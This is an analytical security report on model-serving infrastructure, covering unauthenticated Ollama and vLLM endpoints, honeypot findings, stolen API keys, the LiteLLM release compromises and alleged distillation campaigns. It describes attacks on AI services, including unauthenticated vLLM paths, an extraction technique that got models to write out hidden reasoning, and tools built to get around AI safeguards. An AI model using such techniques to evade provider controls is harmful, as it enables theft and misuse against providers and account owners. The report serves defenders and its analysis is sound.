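Installing a patch doesn't secure keys that have already been stolen. Cyera advises operators whose Ollama servers were reachable from the internet to replace every key that might have been in memory. JFrog's advisory didn't tell LMCache operators how to check whether someone had already attacked their servers. The safest course for an exposed LMCache server is to rebuild it from a clean image and replace its credentials.

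## Internet scans and honeypots: model servers without authentication

Attackers don't need a software flaw if a server accepts requests from anyone. Researchers scan the internet to estimate how many model servers do this. They also run honeypots, decoy servers that record every request, to learn what strangers do with an open server. Most of the evidence concerns Ollama, which is easy to install and to recognise over the internet.

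### Keys, tokens, certificates and proxies

The simplest credential is an API key, which the client sends with every request. When an operator sets a key on Red Hat's version of vLLM, a request with the right key gets code 200, one with no key gets 401, and one with a wrong key gets 403. A key often works until someone revokes it. For example, keys for Ollama's hosted service never expire, so a copy in an old log file might still work years later.

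Short-lived signed tokens reduce this risk. The client proves its identity to a login service, which issues a signed token containing the client's identity, permissions and an expiry time. The model server checks the signature with the login service's public key. A stolen token works like a stolen key, but perhaps for only 15 minutes. However, the server can't easily cancel a token early, and a client with an hour-long asynchronous job needs a new token to collect the result.

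With mutual certificates, the client and server each prove their identity when they connect. The client signs part of the opening exchange with a private key that it never sends, so an attacker who reads the server's logs finds no credential to reuse. However, someone has to issue, renew and revoke a certificate for every client, which is manageable for a company's own machines but awkward for thousands of outside customers.

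The operator can also leave the inference engine without authentication and put a proxy in front of it to check credentials. This protects the engine only if clients can't reach it directly. The operator also has to configure the check, because many proxies forward requests without one by default. Ollama's documentation has sample configurations for a common web proxy and two tunnelling services, and none includes a credential check. Someone who copies one can make the server public even though Ollama still accepts only local connections, because the proxy or tunnel runs on the same machine and forwards outside requests to it.

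### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorisation determines what that caller may do. A hospital's chatbot, for example, needs permission to send prompts to a model but not to replace it.

NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* describes a beta feature in Triton that lets an operator set one credential for running models and another for loading and unloading them. Each credential is a shared secret, so if five administrators use the second one, it doesn't show which of them unloaded a model.

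vLLM's key option doesn't separate permissions in this way. If the operator lets clients load LoRA adapters while the server is running, which is off by default, the key for ordinary prompts also lets its holder load an adapter and change the model's behaviour. vLLM's *Security* advises operators to use a proxy or network controls to restrict those endpoints to administrators.

### Default settings in Ollama, vLLM and Triton

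Ollama's local API has no authentication. By default it listens on 127.0.0.1, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach. Ollama's documentation and OSV's description of the memory leak both give this default, but Cyera's description differs. An operator can open the server to the network by changing one setting, which doesn't turn on authentication.

vLLM has an optional key, but it covers only part of the server. As of October 2026, vLLM's documentation lists the following access rules for a server with a key:

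| Paths | What a caller can do | Key required? |
|---|---|---|
| Those starting with `/v1`, `/v2`, `/inference` or `/cohere` | Use the main endpoints for text, audio and embeddings | Yes |
| `/invocations`, `/generative_scoring`, `/pooling`, `/classify`, `/score`, `/rerank` | Run the model | No |
| `/pause`, `/abort_requests`, `/scale_elastic_ep` | Stop or disrupt other users' requests | No |
| `/update_weights` | Change the model's weights | No |
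| `/tokenize`, `/version`, `/load` | Split text into tokens; see the version and current load | No |
| Developer endpoints, which are off by default | Put the engine to sleep or run internal commands | No |

Even when an operator sets an API key, a stranger can use `/invocations` without it. This endpoint exists for compatibility with SageMaker and gives access to the same models as the usual chat endpoint. An operator who tests only the chat endpoint without the key will get code 401 and may conclude that the server is secure.

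The list also changes between versions. The documentation for an earlier version of vLLM listed `/inference/v1/generate` as open, but that path now requires the key. Operators should therefore repeat the test after every upgrade, sending requests without a key to each path from outside the network. vLLM can also accept requests through gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs, on a separate port with no authentication or encryption. This interface is off unless the operator chooses a port for it.

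By default, Triton accepts web and gRPC requests, and encryption and client certificates for gRPC are off. According to NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, Triton is meant to run behind a gateway that handles authorisation. Triton also blocks changes to its set of models by default, so a stranger who reaches a default server can use its GPU but can't load a new model. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* describes another server that requires no authorisation unless the operator sets a key.

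People disagree about whether missing authentication is a vulnerability or a design choice. NVIDIA leaves authorisation to the gateway in front of Triton. But when Riva, NVIDIA's speech software, included a Triton server without authentication, NVIDIA issued an update to correct it, according to Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Riva Triton Inference Server Missing Authentication Vulnerability* (2025). NVIDIA probably treated Riva differently because its customers received a finished product and had less reason to expect an open server inside it.

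### Four counts of exposed Ollama servers

In September 2025, Cisco published a count of Ollama servers listed by Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports another Shodan search, from April 2026. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a much longer study with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Marr's *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves* reports a 2026 scan by the security company Intruder, which looked for domain names that suggested AI, such as those starting with "ai" or "llm".

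| Scan | Period | Ollama servers | Further result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | Published September 2025 | 1,139 | 214 (18.8%) answered a test prompt |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 in 130 countries | Over 48% advertised tool calling |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Over 25,000 | 8–12% of 254 sampled EU servers had a model in memory |
| Marr | 2026 | Over 5,200 | 1,652 (31%) answered "Hello" |

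The largest total is about 150 times the smallest. Most of this gap comes from differences in method.

### Servers seen once and servers online every day

SentinelLABS counted every host that appeared at any time during the 293 days of scanning, and 36% of them (about 63,000) appeared only once. Many were on home or telecoms networks, where a machine's public address can change. If the study identified hosts by IP address, as internet scans usually do, a home server that got a new address every week would count as about 42 hosts.

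Far fewer servers were online at any one time. The scans recorded 7.23 million observations:

7.23 million / 293 days ≈ 24,700 observations per day

If the scans recorded each available host about once a day, roughly 24,700 hosts were online on an average day. A core of about 23,000 hosts produced nearly 76% of the observations, or around 240 each, which fits this assumption. The estimate is also close to the 25,000 servers that insecurestack found on Shodan, so the two scans may have measured much the same group.

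Cisco's total looks far too low by comparison. insecurestack attributes part of the 22-fold rise since then to better indexing by Shodan, but argues that the number of servers must also have grown a lot. SentinelLABS's data make such growth less likely. They cover at least March to December 2025, and the core hosts appeared on most days of the study, so many thousands of servers must have been online when Cisco published. The searches also differed, since Cisco's sample query looked for the word "Ollama" on the program's usual port, while insecurestack used Shodan's product label.

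Cisco may also have counted some servers that weren't running Ollama. It treated a reply from Uvicorn, a Python web server, as a further sign of Ollama, which is written mostly in Go. A machine that replies this way could be running Ollama behind a Python proxy or running something else.

### Three definitions of an active server

Marr's figure of 31% of servers answering "Hello" isn't directly comparable with Cisco's figure of about 18%, because the two percentages have different denominators. Cisco divided by all the servers it found, about 80% of which had no model installed, while Marr sent the prompt only to servers that listed a model. By Cisco's account, nearly all the servers that had a model answered, so its figure would be close to 100% on Marr's measure. The comparison therefore doesn't support Marr's conclusion that the problem is getting worse.

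Marr's figure may also understate how many servers were open, because some servers that didn't answer had still listed their models without requiring a credential. Some of these may have had a proxy that protected only certain paths, and others may have been too slow or short of memory to answer.

insecurestack's 8–12% measures recent use. By default, Ollama removes a model from memory after five idle minutes and loads it again when a new request arrives. A server with no model in memory could therefore still have answered a prompt. The figure does suggest that people were actively using some of these machines and hadn't just forgotten about them.

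None of the scans can show how many of the servers pose a serious risk, because from outside, a student's project may look the same as a company's server with customer data. SentinelLABS couldn't classify the network type of 16–19% of the hosts it found, let alone identify their owners. Some of the servers are probably honeypots, and all four scans missed servers that can be reached only from a company's internal network. The scans also provide little data on vLLM or Triton, which are more common in large commercial services.

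Default settings seem to make a difference. Marr found 24 open servers, about 0.2%, among more than 12,000 running Open WebUI, a chat interface that requires a login unless the operator turns it off. The tests for the two programs weren't identical, but that is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 0.2% and 31%.

### What a stranger can do with an open server

On a model server without authentication, a stranger can run the model while the owner pays for the electricity or cloud hosting. Ollama's API also lets any caller download new models, delete existing ones, or create a model with a hidden instruction. insecurestack confirmed on its own server that a caller could delete a model without a credential. If a stranger replaces a model with an altered version of the same name, an application that calls the model by name could start using the altered version. Even a server with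 no models is at risk, because a stranger can install one or fill the disk.

Some open servers also give access to paid models. Marr found 518 models that passed requests on to commercial services such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. An owner who signs in to Ollama's hosted service can use its models through the local API, and Ollama adds the owner's credentials to each request. If that API is open to the internet, a stranger can probably use the owner's account without seeing a key.

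SentinelLABS considers tool calling, which 48% of hosts advertise, the most serious risk. Advertising it means only that the model can write a request to use a tool in a format that software can read. A separate application normally decides whether to run the tool and has its own access to files or other services, so a host may advertise tool calling without having any tools. The 48% is therefore an upper limit on the share of hosts with tools connected, and the true share could be much lower. The figure doesn't support SentinelLABS's description of these hosts as able to execute code and use other systems.

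Some open servers appear to handle sensitive work. Among the replies to "Hello", Marr found one assistant that introduced itself as part of a company's cloud management system and another that offered help with health problems. Marr stopped there for ethical reasons, so the replies don't show whether either assistant had access to private data.

### The first requests from strangers

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 "attack sessions" on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of them (88%) in eleven days. They tried more than 73 endpoints for models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and mostly sent harmless text such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states.

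GreyNoise thinks the sender was looking for misconfigured proxies that would give free access to commercial models. The prompts fit this explanation, because even a short answer shows that a model is available, and in some prompts the sender asked which model was replying. GreyNoise attributes the campaign to a professional attacker because both addresses had also been used to try to exploit more than 200 known vulnerabilities. This is decent evidence of hostile intent, although a hosting company can assign the same address to different customers over time.

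A smaller campaign, using 62 IP addresses in 27 countries, tried to make servers contact an outside address, partly through Ollama's function for downloading models. GreyNoise believes security researchers or bug bounty hunters were probably responsible. The total of 91,403 sessions therefore gives an exaggerated impression of the number of attackers, since most sessions were simple questions from two addresses and some of the others were probably research.

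Between 24 March and 11 April 2026, a second network of honeypots received a few dozen similar download requests from three addresses. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* argues that the requests went beyond ordinary research because security services had already flagged the addresses as malicious. One was an exit point for Tor, an anonymity network. Many unrelated people share such an address, so its reputation reveals little about who sent these requests. Zenity Labs saw tests of whether the servers were vulnerable, but no further exploitation.

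Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes sustained attacks on decoy versions of Ollama, the LiteLLM gateway and other AI software, with tools adapted to each program. According to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026), attackers stole credentials, ran commands and mined cryptocurrency. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that attackers also used Zenity's decoys to attack other organisations. A server's owner can therefore face a large bill or a complaint from another company even if the server holds no valuable data.

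### Twelve and a half hours from advisory to attack

The flaw in LMDeploy's image loader, which let a client make the server fetch internal addresses, shows how quickly attackers can use a published advisory. Sysdig's *How attackers exploited LMDeploy LLM Inference Engines in 12 hours* (2026) gives this timeline:

| Event | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|
| Advisory appears on LMDeploy's own GitHub page | 18 April 2026, 15:09 |
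| Advisory appears in GitHub's main database | 21 April, 15:04 |
| First attack on a Sysdig honeypot | 22 April, 03:35 |

The third event came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the second, and about three and a half days after the first publication. Sysdig counts from the later publication date because there is no easy way to search advisories on individual projects' pages. However, Sysdig set up its LMDeploy decoy only after the advisory reached the main database, so the decoy couldn't have recorded earlier attacks.

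The attacker sent ten requests from one address in eight minutes and did much more than check that the flaw existed. The attacker first tried to obtain cloud credentials through the image loader, then tested a port that databases often use. After checking whether the server could contact the outside internet, the attacker read its list of endpoints and tried to disconnect the machines of a distributed LMDeploy server from each other. Finally, the attacker probed three more internal ports in 36 seconds.

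Sysdig found no public exploit code at the time, but the advisory identified the affected file and the missing check. Sysdig suggests that attackers now give such advisories to language models to produce working attacks. This is plausible, but the ten requests are not enough evidence to establish how the attacker prepared them.

Expert Insights reports a case similar to LMDeploy's, with hundreds of attempts to exploit a serious flaw in LiteLLM on the day its developers released a fix. An operator who patches monthly would have been too late in both cases. An LMDeploy operator who waited for official confirmation would also have been too late, because CISA still listed the flaw as a proof of concept on 21 April, hours before the attack.

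Some defences work before a patch is available. On AWS, a newer version of the metadata service gives credentials only to programs that first obtain a token with a special type of request. LMDeploy's image loader can't send that type of request, so the attacker's first attempt would have failed on a server that required the newer version. Sysdig calls requiring it the most worthwhile single control for this kind of flaw.

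### How closely decoys resemble real servers

Honeypots provide good evidence that attackers are looking for model servers, and good evidence of which methods they try first. They provide much weaker evidence of how often attackers succeed, because a decoy is often deliberately vulnerable and rarely has a gateway in front of it. An attack that works on a decoy might fail on a well-run server.

Decoys can also make attacks look less harmful than they are. A decoy has no real customers or private documents, and an attacker who notices this may leave before doing much. The attacker Sysdig observed found no real cloud credentials to steal, so the session doesn't show what the attacker would have done next on a company's server. Careful attackers who target one organisation may never touch a decoy.

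The number of sessions depends on how many decoys a company runs and where it puts them, so it can't be used to estimate the risk to a single server. The time to the first attack also depends on the number of decoys. Suppose random scans reach each server once every 50 days on average. A company with 100 decoys would expect its first attack after about 12 hours, although an individual server would typically go for weeks without one. The 12.5 hours that Sysdig measured therefore shows how fast the quickest attackers can be, and most vulnerable servers probably went longer before being attacked.

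Most of these figures also come from companies that sell security products, which have a reason to publish alarming results. Operators can collect their own evidence by placing a decoy on their internal network. No legitimate program should contact it, so even a single request deserves investigation.

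## Incident reports: stolen API keys and compromised gateways

API keys are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who has them, so authentication protects a model server only while its credentials stay secret. Security companies, providers and the developers of one widely used gateway have described how thieves get these keys and some of what they do with them.

### Why stolen model access sells

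A thief can sell access to a model without handing over the stolen API key. For example, buyers can send their prompts to the thief's server, which adds the key and forwards the prompts to the provider. One key can serve many buyers, and the thief can switch to another key when the owner revokes it.

A thief who resells stolen API access profits at almost any price because the account owner pays for the tokens. If buyers pay $100 for usage that the provider bills at $1,000, the thief gains $100 and the owner loses $1,000. Buyers get a discount and some anonymity, since the provider sees only the owner's account. Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking for this kind of illegal access and uses it in *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*.

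### How keys leak

Developers often paste an API key into their code while testing and then publish the code. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for secrets such as API keys, found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). It counted 1,275,105 leaked secrets for AI services, 81% more than in 2024. These included 113,000 DeepSeek keys. GitHub blocks some common types of secret before publication, but keys from newer providers are more likely to get through.

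Many leaked secrets no longer work. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 (8.8%) were valid. If the same share applied to all the AI secrets, about 112,000 would have worked, but the true share could be quite different.

AI coding assistants may have made leaks more common for a while. GitGuardian reports that code changes written with Anthropic's Claude Code contained 31 secrets per 1,000 changes in August 2025, about 2.4 times the human rate. By December this had fallen to 13, roughly the same as the human rate. GitGuardian also says that 3.2% of these changes, or 32 per 1,000, leaked a secret over the whole year. The two figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing, because the rate for a year can't be higher than the rate in its peak month.

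A key built into a phone app or web page is also exposed, because anyone who has the app or opens the page can extract it. The app or page should call the company's own server, which can hold the key and check who is making the request.

Logs can also leak keys. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug in its gateway that could copy API keys in plain text into spending logs and monitoring data. This happened when a customer's content filter returned the whole request to the gateway. Requests kept working, and the developers listed the incident's duration as unknown.

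Machines that build and test software hold many credentials as well. GitGuardian found 33,185 different secrets in data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through JavaScript packages. At least 3,760 of the secrets still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would have left the others exposed.

Owners often don't revoke leaked keys. Of the secrets GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% a year later. Security Ledger (2026) attributes some of the delay to fear of outages, since revoking a key can break every program that uses it.

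### Stolen cloud credentials and Storm-2139

Cloud companies offer models through the same accounts as storage and servers, so a thief may not need a model's API key. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who stole cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for web applications. They then tried to reach models on ten cloud services. Sysdig, which investigated the attack, believes they intended to sell the access.

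Sysdig saw a tenfold increase in model requests by July 2024, according to CyberInsider. Most of the prompts were for role-playing. Some users came from countries such as Russia, where large technology companies restrict access. CyberInsider also reports costs of over $100,000 a day. At $20 per million output tokens, the normal price of Claude Opus 5.5, $100,000 would buy 5 billion tokens a day, or about 58,000 a second. This is plausible for an account with very high limits and many buyers, but it can't be a typical loss.

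Microsoft sued one such group, which it calls Storm-2139. teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* dates the discovery of the breach to July 2024 and reports evidence that the group also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Microsoft filed the suit in December 2024 against ten unnamed people, and the court let it seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

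Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group made up of "creators", who wrote tools to get around AI services' safeguards, "providers", who adapted and sold the tools, and users, who generated images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. The group got into the AI services with customers' credentials collected from public sources, so it didn't have to break into Microsoft's systems.

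These are a plaintiff's allegations, and Microsoft gives no total for the losses in its account. One email to its lawyers described a proxy with over 3,500 users and a theft that might total millions. But several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame each other, so the numbers aren't reliable.

### Many keys in one gateway

LiteLLM is a gateway that gives a company's applications one address for many model providers. The company stores its provider keys in the gateway and gives each user or application a "virtual key" that works only on the gateway. This is safer in some ways, because users never see the provider keys, and an administrator can revoke one virtual key without affecting anyone else.

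The gateway also concentrates the risk. Suppose a company has 40 applications and uses five providers. If each application holds only the keys it needs, a break-in at one application may expose a key or two, while a break-in at the gateway exposes all five keys and may let the attacker read or change the traffic of all 40 applications.

Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM gateways tested by the security company Wiz still accepted the default key. Corgea's *CVE-2026-59822 LiteLLM MCP Streamable HTTP Auth Bypass* gives the count as 294 of 3,074.

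### The March and October compromises of LiteLLM

In 2026, attackers twice published malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages:

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| How the attack began | Probably with credentials stolen through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used | With a master key that LiteLLM had published by mistake in May |
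| How the attacker published the package | By uploading it directly to PyPI | Through LiteLLM's own release system, which also signed it |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Official container images | Unaffected | Infected for up to 2 hours 40 minutes |

The March packages collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The attack was part of a larger campaign, which Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces from Trivy on 19 March through several other tools to LiteLLM on 24 March.

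A mistake by the attackers exposed the March theft. Version 1.82.8 ran its malicious code whenever any Python program started. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that this code started another Python program, which ran the code again, and so on until the machine ran out of memory. A developer whose computer froze found the cause and published it.

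Estimates of the damage vary widely. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that the attack affected over 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines. If every pipeline had installed the package in those 40 minutes, that would be about 180 installations a second. The figure more likely includes pipelines that could have been exposed, or victims of the wider campaign. Palmer's *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (2026) reports almost 100,000 LiteLLM downloads a month, which would average only about 90 in 40 minutes. Neither figure shows how many organisations lost keys.

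The October attack began with an unrevoked key. In *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, Jensen and Wang (2026) describe their own company's mistakes in unusual detail. On 27 May, LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental system for AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

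The attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later. The agent system held a GitHub token so that agents could propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had no restrictions. The attacker used this token to steal two engineers' tokens and credentials for several internal systems. In those systems, the attacker looked mainly for model providers' API tokens, which is good evidence that model access was itself a target.

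Normally, a special account on a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release a version. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The old rule might not have helped much, because anyone with the owner's token could also have changed it.

After March, LiteLLM built a more isolated release system and began signing its container images. In October the attacker controlled the accounts that ran this system, so the malicious images carried LiteLLM's signature. A signature can't show that the builder's accounts were secure. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware also took provider keys from the gateway's database and installed a back door.

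### Gateway flaws reported in October

A week before the October compromise, the security company Check Point published details of two LiteLLM flaws. The first, CVE-2026-35029, was a missing permission check on a function for changing the gateway's settings. It let any user with a valid key change administrator-only settings, read files on the server and run code there. SEC Consult's *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* describes the same error.

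CVE-2026-59823 was a form of server-side request forgery. A gateway adds a provider key to each request it forwards, so an attacker who can change the destination may receive the key without breaking into the gateway's database.

LiteLLM had fixed the first flaw over six months earlier, in version 1.83.0, released on 30 March. Palmer reports that version 1.83.9 fixes both flaws. But an operator who stopped at 1.83.9 would still have had CVE-2026-59822, a separate flaw with a similar number. According to eSecurity Planet, it let attackers bypass authentication in versions before 1.84.0.

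For CVE-2026-35029, OSV (2026) lists no setting that blocks the attack and suggests restricting who gets API keys. That helps a small team more than a company that gives every employee a virtual key. At such a company, one leaked virtual key with a budget of a few dollars could have exposed every provider key. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three other flaws that let an ordinary user gain administrator access.

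### Thefts that nobody reports

Incident reports overrepresent thefts that were costly and that someone detected. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that the March malware would have kept stealing secrets unnoticed if it had been better coded. That may be too strong, since another researcher could have found it, but the discovery did depend on a bug in the malware.

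Small thefts are easier to miss. If a company spends $10,000 a month on models and a thief adds $300, the bill rises by 3%, which could easily be normal growth. A reseller with 100 stolen keys can spread its customers across them to keep each increase small. A company that does notice may revoke the key without reporting the theft.

The available data can't show how likely a leaked key is to be abused. GitGuardian counts leaks but doesn't know which ones led to theft, and incident reports cover only those that did. Researchers could measure the likelihood directly by publishing test keys with very low spending limits and recording how many of the keys strangers use, and how soon.

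### Defences against stolen keys

The usual defences would have had different effects on the four main incidents:

| Defence | Cloud credentials, 2024 | Storm-2139 | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Would have stopped it if the stolen credentials didn't need model access | Would have stopped image generation with keys meant only for text | Uncertain, because LiteLLM needed some credential that could publish packages | Would probably have stopped the malicious release |
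| Spending caps | Would have limited the loss | Would have limited each owner's loss | Would only have limited later use of stolen model keys | Same as in March |
| Short-lived credentials | Would have helped unless the attacker could return for new ones | Would probably have stopped it, because the published credentials would have expired | Might have stopped it, depending on how soon the attacker used them | Would have stopped it at the first step |
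| Anomaly alerts | Would have shortened it | Would have shortened it | Unlikely to have prevented the release | Might have revealed the intruder in the 11 days before the release |
| Rotation every 90 days | Little effect if the thief acted quickly | Would have disabled older leaked keys | Little effect, because the campaign reached LiteLLM in five days | Would have stopped it at the first step |

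Narrow permissions are the strongest of these measures when the owner knows what a program needs. LiteLLM's agent system needed to propose code changes, so a token limited to that task in a few repositories would have been enough. The owner of a model key can restrict which models it can call and, if the provider allows it, which network addresses can use it. These limits don't stop a thief who wants the owner's model and works from the owner's server.

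A spending cap limits the loss from a stolen key even if nobody notices the theft. If an application normally spends $200 a day and its key has a daily cap of $500, a thief can add at most $300 a day to the bill. But once total spending reaches $500, the owner's application stops working too. Giving each product its own key and cap keeps one theft from stopping every product. The caps have to apply at the provider as well as the gateway, because a thief with the provider key can bypass the gateway.

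Programs that use short-lived tokens from the cloud platform have no permanent key that someone could publish by mistake. Malware on the machine can still request new tokens, as the October malware did. Operators therefore have to remove the malware before they replace the credentials, or it may steal the new ones.

Anomaly alerts only help if someone responds, and not every jump in spending is caused by theft. In July 2026, a LiteLLM bug stopped some customers' prompts from being cached and raised their daily spending to two or three times the normal level. Automatically revoking their keys would have shut down those customers' own services. A safer automatic response is to limit the key's request rate and notify its owner, who can check whether it is being used from new addresses, with new models or at new hours.

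Routine rotation mainly protects against old leaks. With a 90-day schedule, a key stolen at a random time still works for 45 days on average, which comes to $13,500 at $300 a day. On that schedule, LiteLLM's master key would have expired by 25 August, well before the attacker used it, but revoking it in May would have been better. Owners can make revocation less disruptive by practising it and keeping two keys valid during the change, so that programs can switch without an outage.

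None of these measures stops a customer from installing a malicious gateway. A customer who waited a day before installing any new LiteLLM version would have avoided both bad releases. But waiting a day to install an urgent security fix would be dangerous, because attackers can try to exploit a published flaw within hours, as they did with LMDeploy. A reasonable compromise is to delay routine upgrades by a few days and install urgent fixes quickly after testing them on an isolated machine that holds no real keys.

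## Reports of large-scale distillation campaigns

A company can train its model on a competitor's answers without stealing an API key. It can open accounts, or pay someone who has them, and send requests that the API accepts. During 2026, US model providers and government agencies accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a very large scale. The accusers hold most of the evidence and have published little of it.

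### Anthropic's February allegations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, reports over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes them with "high confidence" to three companies:

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests sought | What linked the requests to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
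| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, data analysis and image understanding; later, Claude's reasoning | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by AI agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

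MiniMax accounts for almost 80% of the total and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for less than 1%.

Some of the requests asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others asked it to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which the new model writes many answers and training favours the high-scoring ones, so the model learns from Claude's judgement without copying its text.

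Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When a new Claude model came out, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This shift is consistent with central coordination, but it's weak evidence on its own because many ordinary customers also switch when a better model appears.

### Accusations from the US government and OpenAI

In April 2026, a White House memo accused China of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to copy US models, according to ASIS International. Google had also complained of a campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to Gemini. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge.

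The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in September. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the three US security agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

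On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described attempts to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. The operators moved encrypted reasoning into a new conversation and got a model to write it out, exploiting the same weakness that Panfilov and colleagues found. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the timeline. OpenAI saw the first activity on 1 July and recorded 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation. OpenAI didn't say how many of the 16,000 attempts succeeded.

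### Why valid credentials were enough

Authentication checks whether a request carries a working credential, and these requests did. The accounts were fraudulent because of who ran them and how they intended to use the answers, which an API key doesn't show. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the operators had to hide their identity when they signed up. After that, the gateway handled their requests like any other customer's.

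Limits on each account didn't help much either. Anthropic's totals work out to about 670 exchanges per account. At ten requests a day each, 24,000 accounts would collect 16 million answers in 67 days. Plenty of honest users send more requests than that. In OpenAI's case, users averaged four prompts each over the two busiest days.

Individual prompts were also hard to recognize as abuse. In Anthropic's example, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning, a request that a real analyst might well make. The prompt became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill.

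### Resellers between the provider and the user

Many of the accused companies' requests allegedly went through resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations". These resellers work much like the sellers of stolen access, except that they forward requests through accounts they control and pay for. The provider may never learn who the reseller's customers are.

Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' traffic. Some of the accounts were on third-party cloud platforms, where Anthropic has less information about the customer. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. The agencies also describe software that switches routes when a provider blocks one, and teams that share subscriptions bought in bulk because a flat monthly fee can cost less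 than paying per token.

A reseller could also keep copies of its customers' conversations and sell them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers distillation from purchased conversations much harder to stop than direct attacks. The buyer never contacts the provider, and the people who wrote the prompts may have been ordinary users with no interest in training a model.

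### Finding one campaign across many accounts

A provider has to compare accounts to find a campaign. It can link accounts that share a payment method, network address or device, that become active at the same times, or that send prompts built from the same template. It then examines each group as a single customer. For example, if 400 accounts in a group each send 50 versions of one prompt, no single account stands out, but the group has sent 20,000 versions. Anthropic linked the DeepSeek accounts partly through shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing.

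The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company. They also want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to share information, because a campaign spread over several of them may look small to each one.

Each of these links can have an innocent explanation. Students at one university may share a network address. An open-source coding tool may send the same long instructions from thousands of accounts because each user uses their own API key. A provider that relied only on prompt templates would ban that tool's users as a single campaign. Several independent links are stronger evidence than one, and a shared payment card is harder to explain innocently than a shared template.

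### Lee's simulated accounts

Providers don't publish labelled records of malicious use, so outside researchers have little data for testing detectors. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) instead uses a simulation of an AI provider's customers. About 98% of the simulated sessions were benign, and the rest covered eight kinds of abuse, including distillation, use of stolen credentials and attempts to overload the service.

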